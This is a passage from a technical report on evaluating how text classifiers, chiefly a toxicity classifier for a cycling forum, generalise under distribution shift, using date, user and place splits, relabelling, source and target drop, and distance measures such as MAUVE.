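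The team with the cycling forum can run this test on data it already has. One Civil Comments example, which annotators rated harmless, fits the forum's topic: "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?" A classifier that treats identity terms as signs of toxicity may well hide a post like that. The test can't show how often such posts will appear on the forum, or whether the classifier does worst on some groups because it is biased or because annotators disagree more about the comments in those groups. Koh and colleagues raised the second possibility, but they had too few comments in each group to train a separate model and check.

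WILDS has a selection effect like the one in BOSS, because Koh and colleagues accepted only shifts that caused a large drop in performance. They tried splitting Amazon reviews by product category and by date, and Yelp reviews by user and by date. Many of these splits caused only modest drops, so they were left out of the benchmark and described in an appendix. The ten accepted datasets therefore can't be used to estimate how often realistic shifts do serious harm. The rejected splits are evidence that a realistic shift can be fairly harmless, at least for reviews.

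### Splits by date

Nearly every deployed classifier receives texts written after its training data, so a split by date imitates a shift that is almost certain to happen. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) contains five datasets with dates, two of them text. In one, a model sorts *HuffPost* headlines published from 2012 to 2018 into 11 news categories. In the other, it uses the titles of papers posted on the preprint server arXiv from 2007 to 2022 to assign each paper to one of 172 subject categories.

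Yao and colleagues trained on everything up to a cut-off year and tested on everything after it. They measured in-distribution accuracy on a random tenth of the texts from each training year.

| Task | ID accuracy | Average over later years | Worst later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HuffPost* headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| arXiv titles | 53.8 | 45.9 | 44.1 |

In both tasks, the worst later year was less than two points below the average of the later years, which suggests that much of the loss came soon after the cut-off. One cause was that the best label for some phrases changed, although the category definitions stayed the same. For example, "neural network attack" used to be typical of computer security papers but later became more common in machine learning papers.

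None of the 13 training methods that Yao and colleagues compared was consistently better than ordinary training. Updating the model year by year did raise the average on arXiv titles from 45.9% to 50.3%, probably because the last updates used the most recent papers. In their second procedure, the evaluator trains a model on data up to each point in time and tests it only on the next few periods. This is closer to practice for a team that retrains regularly. If the forum's team planned to retrain every January, a score averaged over five later years would probably be too pessimistic.

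Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, kept the test period fixed and varied the training period, because a model that does worse on 2020 texts than on 2015 texts may do so only because the 2020 texts are harder. The training sets were about the same size. They used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on eight tasks, and scored the classification tasks by F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model finds.

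The largest effect was in a task where the model predicts an American politician's party from a tweet. The model trained on 2015 tweets scored 91.4 on other tweets from 2015 and 48.4 on tweets from 2020, a loss of 43 points. But a model trained on 2020 tweets scored only 78.0 on the 2020 test, so only about 30 of the 43 points are due to old training data. Class frequencies had also changed, with Republican tweets outnumbering Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015 and the ratio reversed by 2020.

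Luu and colleagues summarised each task in a single number. Let S(t′→t) be the score of a model trained on period t′ and tested on period t. They computed

D(t′→t) = −[S(t′→t) − S(t→t)] × sign(t′ − t)

and fitted a straight line to D as t′ varies. The sign factor makes losses negative for older training data and positive for newer data, so that the points lie along one rising line instead of a V. The slope, averaged over test periods, is the number of points lost per step in time. It was 7.72 for the party task and 5.46 for guessing which of three news publishers an article came from, but only 0.26 for predicting star ratings from Yelp reviews, where five years cost about one point.

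The rate depends on the task as well as the website. Another task with tweets, deciding whether a name refers to a person, an organisation or a place, had a slope of 0.96, an eighth of the slope for party affiliation. Newer unlabelled text helped little. When Luu and colleagues gave the 2015 party classifier extra pretraining on unlabelled tweets from 2020, its score on the 2020 test rose from 48.4 to 50.8, while the model trained on labelled tweets from 2020 scored 78.0.

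Toxicity was not among the eight tasks, so the results don't give the team a rate for its classifier. The team can split Civil Comments by date, but the comments span 2015 to 2017 and the forum's posts begin in 2026. A small drop between the first and last year of comments would be weak evidence about a nine-year gap. Date splits can also miss sudden changes. Yao and colleagues deliberately chose datasets that changed gradually, but a fatal accident or a new helmet law could change the forum's discussions within a day.

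### Splitting a chatbot's prompts three ways

A more recent study compares splits by time, user and place within one source. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used WildChat, a collection of about a million requests that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. The collectors had offered free access in exchange for permission to use the data. Seegmiller and Preum kept 479,000 unique opening prompts that software had identified as English, together with the models' replies. Their framework, LENS, divides them in three ways:

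- By time, they sorted the prompts by date and cut them into 12 equal parts, which they call months.
- By user, they treated each internet address as one person and grouped people by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day. Eight groups had enough data.
- By place, they used the location of the internet address. Nine places had enough data, among them California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

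Combining training and test parts gave 192 settings with 27 different training sets. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three open language models on each training set to imitate replies from OpenAI's models, producing 81 models. They compared each one with a reference model that had the same starting point but was trained on prompts of the same kind as the test prompts. For example, if the test prompts came from Tokyo, the reference model was trained on other prompts from Tokyo, while the other model might have been trained on prompts from California. Both models answered 100 test prompts per setting, and GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, judged which answer was better or declared a tie.

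Seegmiller and Preum also measured how similar the training and test prompts were. Their main measure, MAUVE, compares how two collections of texts are distributed over groups of similar texts. It ranges from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning the collections are more alike. Two random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96. The shares in the table are averages over the three starting models and don't quite add up to 100%.

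| Split | Settings | MAUVE | Lost to reference model | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Over all settings, the model trained on other prompts lost 73% of the comparisons, meaning that GPT-4o rated the reference model's answer higher, possibly by a narrow margin. Seegmiller and Preum call this an average loss of 73%, which is easy to misread as a 73% drop in performance or as 73% of the answers being wrong. The figure can't be converted into a drop in accuracy, because the task is following instructions, not classification, and has no fixed set of labels.

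In the comparisons over time, the model with older data lost 44%, only slightly more than the roughly 41% it would have lost to an equally good model with the same number of ties. The difference is small partly because of the design. For a test on month 5, the reference model trained on a sample from months 0 to 5 and the model with older data on a sample from, say, months 0 to 2, so both had learned from the early months. Losses still tended to increase with the delay between training and test data.

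The results for user groups are harder to explain. Prompts from different groups were slightly more alike than those from different periods (0.61 against 0.54), yet the model trained on another group almost never outperformed the reference model. One possible reason is that people who sent many prompts often reused a template with small changes, as Seegmiller and Preum found when they read a sample. They kept identical prompts out of both training and test data, but a reference model may still have been trained on near-copies of the test prompts. That would be a real advantage in serving those same people, but the result would be weaker evidence of how well the model would serve new people with similar habits.

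Splitting by place produced by far the largest shift as measured by MAUVE, but some of that shift may come from language. One of the sample prompts from Paris is in French, though the study was meant to cover only English. The groups are also partly confounded with time, since people who joined late could only have written late prompts. Splitting one source by one property therefore doesn't guarantee that only that property changes.

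The study is a reason to test the forum's toxicity classifier on different kinds of members as well as on different periods. Newcomers might write quite differently from members who have posted daily for ten years. The study's percentages don't carry over to the forum, because a toxicity classifier only chooses between two labels, and many differences that affect the quality of a written answer wouldn't change that choice.

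### A new test set for an old dataset

Any way of splitting a source leaves both parts with whatever the whole source has in common. This has been a serious problem with RVL-CDIP, the standard dataset for sorting pages into types such as letter, invoice and email. Its 400,000 scanned pages, in 16 categories, all date from before 2006 and come from an archive of documents that US tobacco companies released because of lawsuits. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, surveyed 34 papers that report results on the dataset and found that 23 tested document classification on no other dataset.

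Larson and other colleagues had released a newer test set, RVL-CDIP-N, in 2022. It contains 1,002 documents from web searches and a public repository of government and legal records. Most date from after 2006, and many never existed on paper. The collectors kept RVL-CDIP's labelling conventions, so a handwritten letter is labelled "handwritten" rather than "letter". They also matched its format, taking only the first page of each document, converting it to greyscale and scaling it to a similar size. In this report's terms, they aimed for covariate shift without concept shift.

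The next table gives the accuracy of five models on both test sets. Some models classify the image of a page, while others classify text that character-recognition software has extracted from it. The last column shows the results on RVL-CDIP-N when Larson and Leach trained the same models on corrected labels.

| Model | Input | RVL-CDIP | RVL-CDIP-N | RVL-CDIP-N, corrected training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
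| DiT | Image | 92.8 | 71.2 | 86.9 |
| BERT | Text | 92.3 | 86.6 | 91.7 |
| RoBERTa | Text | 92.5 | 88.8 | 92.5 |
| LayoutLMv3 | Image, text and layout | 94.8 | 83.7 | 97.2 |
| SigLIP 2 (not trained on RVL-CDIP) | Image | 54.0 | 93.1 | – |

On the old test set, DiT and the two text models score within a point of one another. On the new one, DiT's score falls by almost 22 points, BERT's by 6 and RoBERTa's by 4. Splitting the tobacco archive probably would not have revealed this difference, because nearly all of its pages are scans of old paper.

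Larson and Leach's audit also shows why scores on the old test set were so high. They compared all 400,000 pages with written definitions of the categories, which the original release lacked, and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. They also found that 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data, and that 92% of the pages in a large sample carried an identification code stamped on them for the lawsuits. A classifier that used only these codes reached 69% accuracy, where guessing would give about 6%. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, the accuracy of Donut, a model that reads page images, fell from 95.2% to 84.2%.

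So an ID score can be too high, which makes the drop to a new source look larger than the real loss of skill. A new random split wouldn't fix this, because the validation set, a second held-out part of RVL-CDIP, had almost the same share of duplicates as the test set, and the codes appear throughout the archive. Civil Comments may also have its own patterns throughout, such as phrases that only its commenters used, and the team wouldn't notice them by testing on more Civil Comments.

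The new test set has weaknesses too. Its collectors included only clear examples, and they found too few modern documents for four of the 16 categories, including advertisements and presentations. SigLIP 2, which was not trained on RVL-CDIP, correctly classified 93.1% of the new pages but only 54.0% of the old ones. Wrong labels in the old set explain part of this gap, but the new pages are probably also easier to recognise. Ordinary modern documents, which include unclear cases, might therefore cause larger drops than those in the table.

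The mix of categories also affects the scores. Handwritten pages make up 176 of the 1,002 documents, or 18%, compared with 6% of the old test set. LayoutLMv3 gained 13 points on RVL-CDIP-N after training on corrected labels. Almost all of that gain came from handwritten pages, because it had recognised fewer than a third of them before. With the old mix, the same improvement would have added only about 5 points. The set is also small, so at an accuracy of 90%, sampling error is about 2 points either way for the whole set and about 6 points for a category of average size.

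Collecting new material also made it possible to test on documents that fit none of the categories. A companion set, RVL-CDIP-O, has 2,915 such documents, including sheet music and court filings. Larson and Leach checked whether 13 models were less confident about these than about RVL-CDIP-N. With a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of RVL-CDIP-N, even the best model accepted 59.5% of the documents it should have rejected.

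### Choosing between the three methods

| | Pairing two datasets | Splitting one source | Collecting a new test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Computing time, plus matching the labels | Computing time, if the data record dates, users or groups | Finding and labelling every text |
| Control | Little: many properties change at once | One chosen property, though others may change with it | Source, period and labelling rule, as far as suitable texts exist |
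| Realism | Depends on whether an existing dataset happens to resemble the deployment | Good for the chosen property, if the deployment crosses the same line | Potentially the best, if the texts come from the deployment or somewhere similar |
| Shifts it can miss | Gradual change within a source; the deployment's own topics and users | Everything that stays the same throughout the source, often including the labelling rule | Unclear or rare texts that collectors skip; changes after collection |

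Pairing with a large existing dataset from another source can help where splitting one source or collecting a new test set is weak, provided that the labels in both datasets mean roughly the same thing. A split of Civil Comments can't show whether the classifier depends on the style of news sites, and a few hundred new posts may contain too few toxic ones to test the classifier well on a particular kind of insult.

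For the forum, the team can choose a method for each difference between training and deployment in its table. A date split gives a first indication of whether the age of the comments matters, and scores by identity group show whether the classifier treats certain names as warning signs. If the data identify commenters, the team can also hold out some of them to imitate new members. To test the change from a news site to a cycling forum, the team needs either a well-matched second dataset or posts from the forum itself.

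The team needs new labels to reproduce the forum's labelling policy, and it can learn more by having two groups label the same posts. Labels from annotators who follow the Civil Comments definition would show how well the classifier handles the forum's language, and labels from moderators who follow the forum's own rules would show how often it makes the decision the forum wants. If the classifier agreed with the annotators on 88% of posts and with the moderators on 79% (invented figures), the 9-point difference would come from the labels, since the posts and the classifier are the same.

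## Checking the labels and separating difficulty from shift

An evaluator has to rule out other causes before attributing a classifier's lower score on a second dataset to poor generalisation. The annotators of that dataset may have followed a different definition, or the evaluator may have forced their labels into classes that don't fit. Some labels may be wrong, and some texts may be hard for any model.

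### One word, several definitions

The problem is easiest to see in datasets of abusive language, which use overlapping terms for different things. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) compares the definitions behind six English datasets. The Waseem dataset of tweets has 11 criteria for hate speech, including using a sexist or racial slur and supporting a problematic hashtag. The Davidson dataset, also of tweets, limits hate speech to language that expresses hatred towards a group or aims to humiliate or insult its members, and labels other rude language "offensive". A slur used as a joke between friends could therefore be hate speech in the first dataset and only offensive in the second. Fortuna and colleagues found no definitions for Toxkaggle, a large set of Wikipedia comments.

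They also ran Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, on all six datasets. Perspective uses the same definition of toxicity as Civil Comments, so its results are a rough guide for the team with the cycling forum. Perspective was much better at distinguishing toxic or offensive messages from harmless ones than at recognising racism, aggression or threats. Its F1 for "hate speech" was higher on Davidson than on Hateval, a set of tweets about immigrants and women, and lower still on Toxkaggle. Part of this variation may come from class frequencies, since F1 tends to be lower for rare classes.

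Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, trained a classifier on toxic and harmless Wikipedia comments and tested it on tweets. It caught 94% of the tweets that annotators of the Founta dataset had called abusive, but the training data was poorly suited to finding sexist or racist tweets. Annotators considered a few Founta tweets normal even though they belonged to an explicitly offensive topic, and the classifier got only 26% of those right. Many of them probably contain swearing that attacks nobody, which the forum's rules permit.

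A later study by Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021), *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models generalize across datasets?*, covered nine datasets and 1,698 classifiers of four types. Classifiers trained to recognise "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" texts transferred better than those trained on "hate speech". The researchers then used a further model to find which properties predicted a classifier's score on a different dataset. A good score on the classifier's own dataset was necessary, but the training class, the target class and the share of unfamiliar vocabulary mattered just as much.

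Good transfer can be misleading too. In *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, Yin and Zubiaga (2021) describe two datasets where models trained on either one did well on the other. Researchers attributed this to the similar search terms used to collect the two datasets.

### Forcing labels into shared classes

Comparing datasets with different classes requires mapping those classes onto a common set. The Davidson dataset contains about 25,000 tweets, roughly 6% labelled hate speech, 77% offensive and 17% neither. Three teams reduced these classes to two, and each treated the offensive tweets differently. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, counted them as non-hate. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, seem to have left them out, since only 5,451 tweets remained. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful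 Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) counted them as hate, with a warning that this simplification affects comparisons between datasets.

| Mapping of the Davidson dataset | "Offensive" becomes | Share of hate |
|---|---|---|
| Gröndahl and colleagues | Non-hate | About 6% |
| Antypas and Camacho-Collados | Left out | 25% |
| *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* | Hate | About 83% |

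A classifier that reproduced the first mapping perfectly would get less than a quarter of the same tweets right under the third. Gröndahl and colleagues found that none of their models transferred well to any other dataset. They suggested this was because the datasets shared too few words or contained different kinds of hate speech, but their mapping may also have contributed.

Sentiment datasets have similar problems. On a five-star scale, it isn't obvious whether two stars mean "negative" or "neutral". BOSS avoids this question by leaving out two- and four-star reviews, but that probably also removes many of the unclear cases. On a dataset without neutral texts, every "neutral" answer from a three-class classifier counts as an error. Even classes with the same name may differ. A three-star product review often praises one thing and criticises another, whereas a neutral tweet may contain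 no opinion at all ("kick-off is at eight"). Reviewers also choose the stars for their own reviews, while strangers usually label the tweets.

If several label mappings are defensible, the evaluator can score the classifier under each. If the score changes by ten points depending on the mapping, it is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles unfamiliar language.

### Instructions, mistakes and hard texts

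Annotators with similar definitions may still work under different instructions. *xList-Hate* (2026) points out that legal, institutional and scholarly definitions of hate speech diverge, and that datasets inherit these differences through their guidelines. The rule for combining votes also matters. Antypas and Camacho-Collados called a text hateful if at least two annotators did, even when they were a minority. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) suggests including a dataset's guidelines in a language model's prompt to specify which rule applies. However, if the guidelines have fixed wording, the model may use that wording to identify the dataset.

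Plain mistakes lower the score in a predictable way if they are random. Suppose a classifier with two classes has a true accuracy of a, and a share e of the test labels is wrong, independently of the classifier's own errors. Its measured accuracy is then

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a classifier's true accuracy is 90% and 10% of the test labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 82%. An evaluator who compared this with its accuracy on a clean source dataset would see an 8-point drop caused by label errors rather than shift.

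Real labels can be much worse than that. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two specialists reviewed the 597 of 1,922 cases where a classifier disagreed with the labels in HateXplain, a dataset of posts from Twitter and Gab. They found 335 of those labels problematic. If the classifier was right in all 335 cases, its accuracy would rise from 69% to 86%. That is probably too generous, because a doubtful label doesn't make the classifier's answer correct, and because the specialists reviewed only disagreements, so some of the labels the classifier matched may also be wrong.

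In *PersonaHate* (2026), a model trained on synthetic hate speech reached an F1 of 70.9% on HateXplain and 89.8% on another dataset, HateBenchSet. The paper describes its models' performance as relatively stable across datasets and takes this as a sign that its labels agree reasonably well with several human standards. The 19-point difference could come from a different labeling rule in HateXplain, from its doubtful labels or from harder posts, and we can't tell which from the two scores alone.

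Some texts are hard to classify because they lack information that anyone would need to label them. One tweet in Antypas and Camacho-Collados' collection consists of the words "Meanwhile in Spain" and a hashtag against immigration. Their best model classified it as hateful and the dataset labels it as not hateful, but a reader can hardly tell which is right without knowing what the writer was responding to. A test set full of such tweets will produce low scores for every model, including one trained on tweets from the same source.

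### Relabelling a sample

The forum's team can deal with differences in definition by labelling some texts again under its own policy.

1. The moderators write down their rule, with borderline cases. "That junction is a bloody disgrace" would go in as an example of what they allow.
2. The team draws a random sample from each dataset, say 400 Civil Comments and 400 posts from the social network. It mixes them and hides the original labels and, as far as possible, the source.
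3. Two or more moderators label every text independently, and the team measures their agreement.
4. The moderators settle their disagreements. The team then compares the new labels with the original ones and reads the texts on which they differ.
5. The team scores the classifier twice on each sample, without retraining it, once against the original labels and once against the new ones.

A common measure for step 3 is Krippendorff's alpha:

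α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) relabelled three existing datasets under written guidelines. Alpha was 0.71 for sentiment and 0.68 for stance (whether a writer is for or against something), but only 0.52 for hate speech, even with the United Nations definition. If the forum's moderators do no better, its policy is unclear in many cases, and a classifier can't be expected to match their decisions closely.

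If the old labels in step 4 are nearly always stricter, the two groups followed different rules. Differences in both directions with no visible pattern are more likely to be mistakes.

Suppose the classifier gets 93% of the comments and 78% of the posts right by the original labels, as in the first example of a paired-dataset test. By the moderators' labels, it gets 91% and 87% right (these figures are also invented). The drop shrinks from 15 points to 4. With 400 texts in each sample, the margin of error for that difference is also about 4 points, so the remaining drop may be due to chance.

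### Source drop and target drop

Texts that are hard to classify remain hard after relabeling. To find out how hard the second dataset is, the team needs a reference model trained on other texts from the same source as that dataset, like the reference models in Seegmiller and Preum's study. The comparison with the transferred classifier is fairest if both models have the same starting point, a similar number of training texts and equally careful tuning.

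Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, defined two drops. Let SS be the score of a model trained and tested on the source, ST the score of the same model on the target, and TT the score of a reference model trained and tested on the target. Then

source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

source drop = target drop + (SS − TT)

Suppose a classifier scores 90 on its source and 60 on the target, where the reference model scores 65. The source drop is 30 and the target drop is 5. The other 25 points are the difference between the two models' scores on their home datasets, and the transfer didn't cause them. If the reference model had scored 88, the source drop would still be 30, but the target drop would be 28, and the classifier would have a serious problem with the target.

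The two drops can have opposite signs. A classifier tested on an easier dataset may score higher than it did on its original dataset and still do worse than a model trained on the easier one, so a higher score doesn't rule out a problem.

### What Calderon and colleagues found

Calderon and colleagues collected data for seven language tasks, each with five or six domains, such as reviews of books, software and airlines for sentiment analysis. Every domain had enough labelled data to serve as both source and target. They measured more than 14,000 shifts using 21 models, which were either fine-tuned or prompted with examples. The table gives the results for DeBERTa, a large fine-tuned model, on four of the tasks. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, a model judges the opinion about a particular feature, such as a laptop's battery.

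| Task | Average score in own domain | Average score in other domains | Worst source drop | Worst target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.2 | 94.1 | 9.6 | 10.3 |
| Language inference | 90.4 | 88.9 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 72.0 | 50.2 | 35.5 | 34.5 |
| Question answering | 74.5 | 74.1 | 6.3 | 2.7 |

The average source drop equals the average target drop when every domain serves as both source and target, because both averages use the same in-domain scores. The distinction between the two drops matters for a single pair, and even more for a suite whose makers chose the targets for their difficulty. Calderon and colleagues concluded that studies using such suites exaggerate how fragile models are.

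In language inference, the difference between the two in-domain scores explained 83% of the variance in fine-tuned models' source drops but only 6% of the variance in their target drops. The first figure is high partly because that difference is one of the two components of the source drop, but it does show that domains varied more in difficulty than in how well models transferred to them. Difficulty explained less in sentiment analysis, where the figures were 34% and 8%. A model's score in a new domain was more closely related to the reference score than to its own source score. The rank correlations were 0.82 with the reference score and −0.28 with the source score in language inference, and 0.42 and 0.28 in sentiment analysis. A high source score is therefore a poor basis for predicting which new domains a model will do well in.

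Calderon and colleagues left out shifts between datasets with different annotation guidelines to isolate the effect of topic. They expected larger drops where several things change at once. The small average drops they found for sentiment and inference therefore shouldn't be applied to a pair such as Civil Comments and Implicit Hate.

Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz also kept the labelling rule fixed in *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, a study of abusive language. Their 20 annotators used one set of guidelines to label 100,000 English tweets, divided equally among religion, gender, race, politics and sports. On average, models tested on a new topic scored 96% as high as a model trained on that topic. The model trained on sports fell from 85.3 on sports to about 80 on politics, a source drop of about 5 points. The model trained on politics scored only 80.8 on politics,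 so the target drop was about 1 point. A change of topic alone seems to lower scores only slightly when the platform, period and annotators stay the same.

### Real figures for pairs of abuse datasets

Published scores allow a rough version of this calculation for datasets with different labelling rules. Antypas and Camacho-Collados trained some models on single datasets and others on all their datasets together, and the models trained on all the datasets can serve as reference models. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, trained a classifier on OLID, tested it on the English part of another set of tweets, MLMA, and then added MLMA's own training data. All scores are macro-F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, multiplied by 100.

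| Training → test | Own dataset | Transferred | Approximate reference | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHS → AYR | 89.3 | 66.8 | 85.5 | 22.5 | 18.7 |
| MHS → Hateval | 89.3 | 65.5 | 57.1 | 23.8 | −8.4 |
| HTPO → MHS | 73.5 | 77.5 | 84.0 | −4.0 | 6.5 |
| OLID → MLMA | 79.5 | 43.1 | 51.2 to 53.8 | 36.4 | 8.1 to 10.7 |

MHS contains social media comments rated for hatefulness, AYR extends the Waseem dataset, and HTPO consists of tweets about the 2020 US election. The source drop is almost the same in the first two rows. On AYR, most of the drop remains when the transferred classifier is compared with a model trained on AYR's training data. On Hateval, the transferred classifier does better than the stand-in. In the third row, the score rises by 4 points but is still 6.5 points below the attainable score.

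The stand-in is fairly good for AYR, where another model scored 87.2 after training on all datasets and 87.7 after training on AYR alone. It is less convincing for Hateval. A model trained on a dozen datasets with conflicting definitions may do worse on one of them than a model trained on that one alone, so the target drop of −8.4 may be misleading.

Ren and colleagues attribute the 36-point drop in the last row mainly to differences in annotation standards. Their mapping was rough, since a tweet counted as inoffensive only if its sole label was "normal", and even one labeled only "fearful" counted as offensive. But if different standards were the main cause, training on MLMA's labels should have recovered most of the loss, and it recovered only 8 to 11 points. Class balance could also explain the drop. Only 11.8% of the English test tweets are inoffensive, so labeling every tweet offensive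 would give a macro-F1 of 46.9. The transferred classifier scored lower than that, and the models trained on MLMA scored only 4 to 7 points higher.

The same question is open for BOSS's sentiment suite. The T5 trained on Amazon reviews had a source drop of 41 points on SemEval's tweets. If a T5 trained on SemEval instead scored 70 on those tweets (an invented figure), the target drop would be 20 points, about half the source drop.

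### What a reference model can't correct

A reference model learns whatever raises its score on the target dataset, including the habits of the dataset's annotators. If the annotators of the social network posts marked everything containing "bloody" as toxic, the reference model would learn to do the same, and the other classifier's correct decisions would count as failures in the target drop. The target drop therefore mixes differences in definition with real trouble with unfamiliar language, and relabelling is the way to separate the two.

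Scoring both models against the moderators' labels solves only part of this. The reference model was not trained on labels that follow the forum's policy, so its score would no longer show what is attainable. A proper reference would need such labels for its training texts, and producing them is far more work than labelling 400 posts.

Near-duplicates and telltale marks, like the lawsuit codes in RVL-CDIP, can push the reference score too high and exaggerate the target drop. Too little training data lowers the reference score and makes the drop look smaller. The team can check for this by training the reference model on half the data and then on all of it. If the score is higher with all the data, a bigger dataset would probably raise it further. Random label errors also shrink the target drop. Under the formula above, they multiply it by 1 − 2e, so with 10% wrong labels a true accuracy gap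 of 10 points looks like 8.

A small target drop doesn't make a classifier good enough to use, either. If the scores of 90, 60 and 65 in the worked example are accuracies, the classifier transfers well but still gets four in ten target texts wrong. If the forum's posts are equally hard, the classifier would wrongly hide some of them, even if a model trained on the forum would do little better.

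## Comparing the test shift with the deployment shift

Moderators need weeks to label posts, but the posts are already on the forum. The team can use a random sample of them to check how closely a candidate test set resembles the deployment before anyone labels anything. This check compares only texts, so it can't detect whether two groups of annotators followed different rules.

### Three distances and a baseline

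The size of the induced shift is the distance from the training data to the test set, and the size of the deployment shift is the distance from the training data to the deployment sample. The distance from the test set to the deployment sample shows whether the two shifts lead to similar texts. For the cycling forum, the team can measure all three distances as follows.

1. Draw posts at random from several ordinary weeks, without filtering by keyword or length. A sample from one weekend might consist mostly of arguments about a single race.
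2. Take samples of the same size from Civil Comments and from each candidate test set. Seegmiller and Preum used 1,000 texts per side.
3. Remove marks that give away a text's source but never reach the toxicity classifier, such as signatures and formatting codes.
4. Compute the three distances with at least two measures of different kinds.
5. Draw two random, non-overlapping samples of that size from one source and compute the distance between them. Repeat this many times, and do the same for the other sources.
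6. Compare the three distances with the range of values from step 5.

Step 5 provides a baseline, because few measures give exactly zero for two samples from the same source. Seegmiller and Preum built their baseline from 72 random pairs of samples. Of their four main measures, MAUVE separated real shifts from random pairs most clearly, while perplexity, which reflects how improbable a text is under a language model, barely separated them. A distance within the baseline range may be due to chance, but one outside it doesn't necessarily mean the shift is harmful, since even trivial differences stand out in large samples.

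### Averages and clusters

The simplest measure uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model such as SimCSE produces for texts. The team averages the embeddings of all texts in a collection, then takes the cosine of the angle between the averages u and v of two collections:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A cosine of 1 means that the averages point in the same direction. The similarity scores in BOSS are cosines of this kind, multiplied by 100. But an average doesn't show how varied the texts are. If half of one forum's posts are about bicycle repairs and half are about local politics, their average may be close to that of a forum about cycle-lane policy, even though hardly any individual posts are alike.

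MAUVE keeps more of this detail. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed it to compare machine-generated text with human text, but it works for any two collections of text.

1. Embed every text from both collections.
2. Sort all the embeddings together into clusters, and count what share of each collection falls into each cluster. This gives two histograms, P and Q.
3. Mix the histograms in different proportions, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1.
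4. For each mixture, compute how far P and Q diverge from it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P|R) = Σ P(j) log(P(j)/R(j)), where j runs over the clusters.
5. Turn each divergence into a number between 0 and 1 with exp(−c × KL), where c is a fixed scaling constant. Plot the resulting pairs as a curve and take the area under it.

The area is 1 only if the two histograms are identical. The mixtures are necessary because KL(P|Q) is infinite if any cluster contains forum posts but no test texts. One of the two divergences in step 4 is large when the test set has many texts of a kind that the forum lacks, and the other is large when the forum has many posts of a kind that the test set lacks. The second problem is usually worse for a forecast, because a test can't reveal errors on posts unlike any it contains. The team should therefore read some posts from clusters with few test texts.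 It should also compare MAUVE values only if they were computed with the same embedding model, number of clusters and c.

### A classifier that tells two sources apart

Another approach is to train a second classifier to predict which source a text came from. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) presents this idea as a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. If the classifier can't do better than chance on new texts, the test has found no difference between the sources.

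*DAdEE* (2024) describes a common version. The researcher splits the texts from both sources into two equal parts, trains a simple linear classifier on one part and measures its error rate ε on the other. The distance, known as the proxy A-distance, is

d = 2(1 − 2ε)

With equal numbers of texts from each source, a classifier that guesses has ε = 0.5 and d = 0, one that gets 90% of the texts right has d = 1.6, and one that separates the sources perfectly has d = 2. If the two sets were random halves of one source, with 1,000 held-out texts, d would usually fall between about −0.12 and 0.12 by chance.

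*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses the same kind of split but reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead of the error rate. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random text from one source above a random text from the other, so 0.5 is chance level. The researchers trained their classifier from scratch so that pretraining data would not influence the measurement.

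With a linear classifier based on words, the team can list the words that best separate the sources. If these are usernames or leftover formatting codes, step 3 of the procedure was incomplete. If they are "derailleur" and "helmet", the toxicity classifier will face the same difference in deployment. A powerful classifier is less useful here, because it may separate almost any two websites nearly perfectly. All three distances would then be close to 2, and the team couldn't tell which test set was nearest.

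### Vocabulary, structure and meaning

A single distance doesn't show how two sources differ. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (Chang, Halder and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures three kinds of difference separately, comparing each text with the whole training set.

Vocabulary drift concerns content words, mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. For a text with n content words, it is

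−(1/n) Σ log P_train(w)

where P_train(w) is how often the word w occurs among the content words of the training data. Rare words raise the value even if their meaning is familiar. "The dog was happy" and "The beagle was ecstatic" therefore differ greatly in vocabulary.

Structural drift measures how unusual a text's sequences of parts of speech are, regardless of the words themselves. A simple model learns from the training data how likely each part of speech is after the four before it, and drift is high if a new text has unlikely sequences. A forum post such as "new chain, same noise, any ideas?" may score high because it has no verb.

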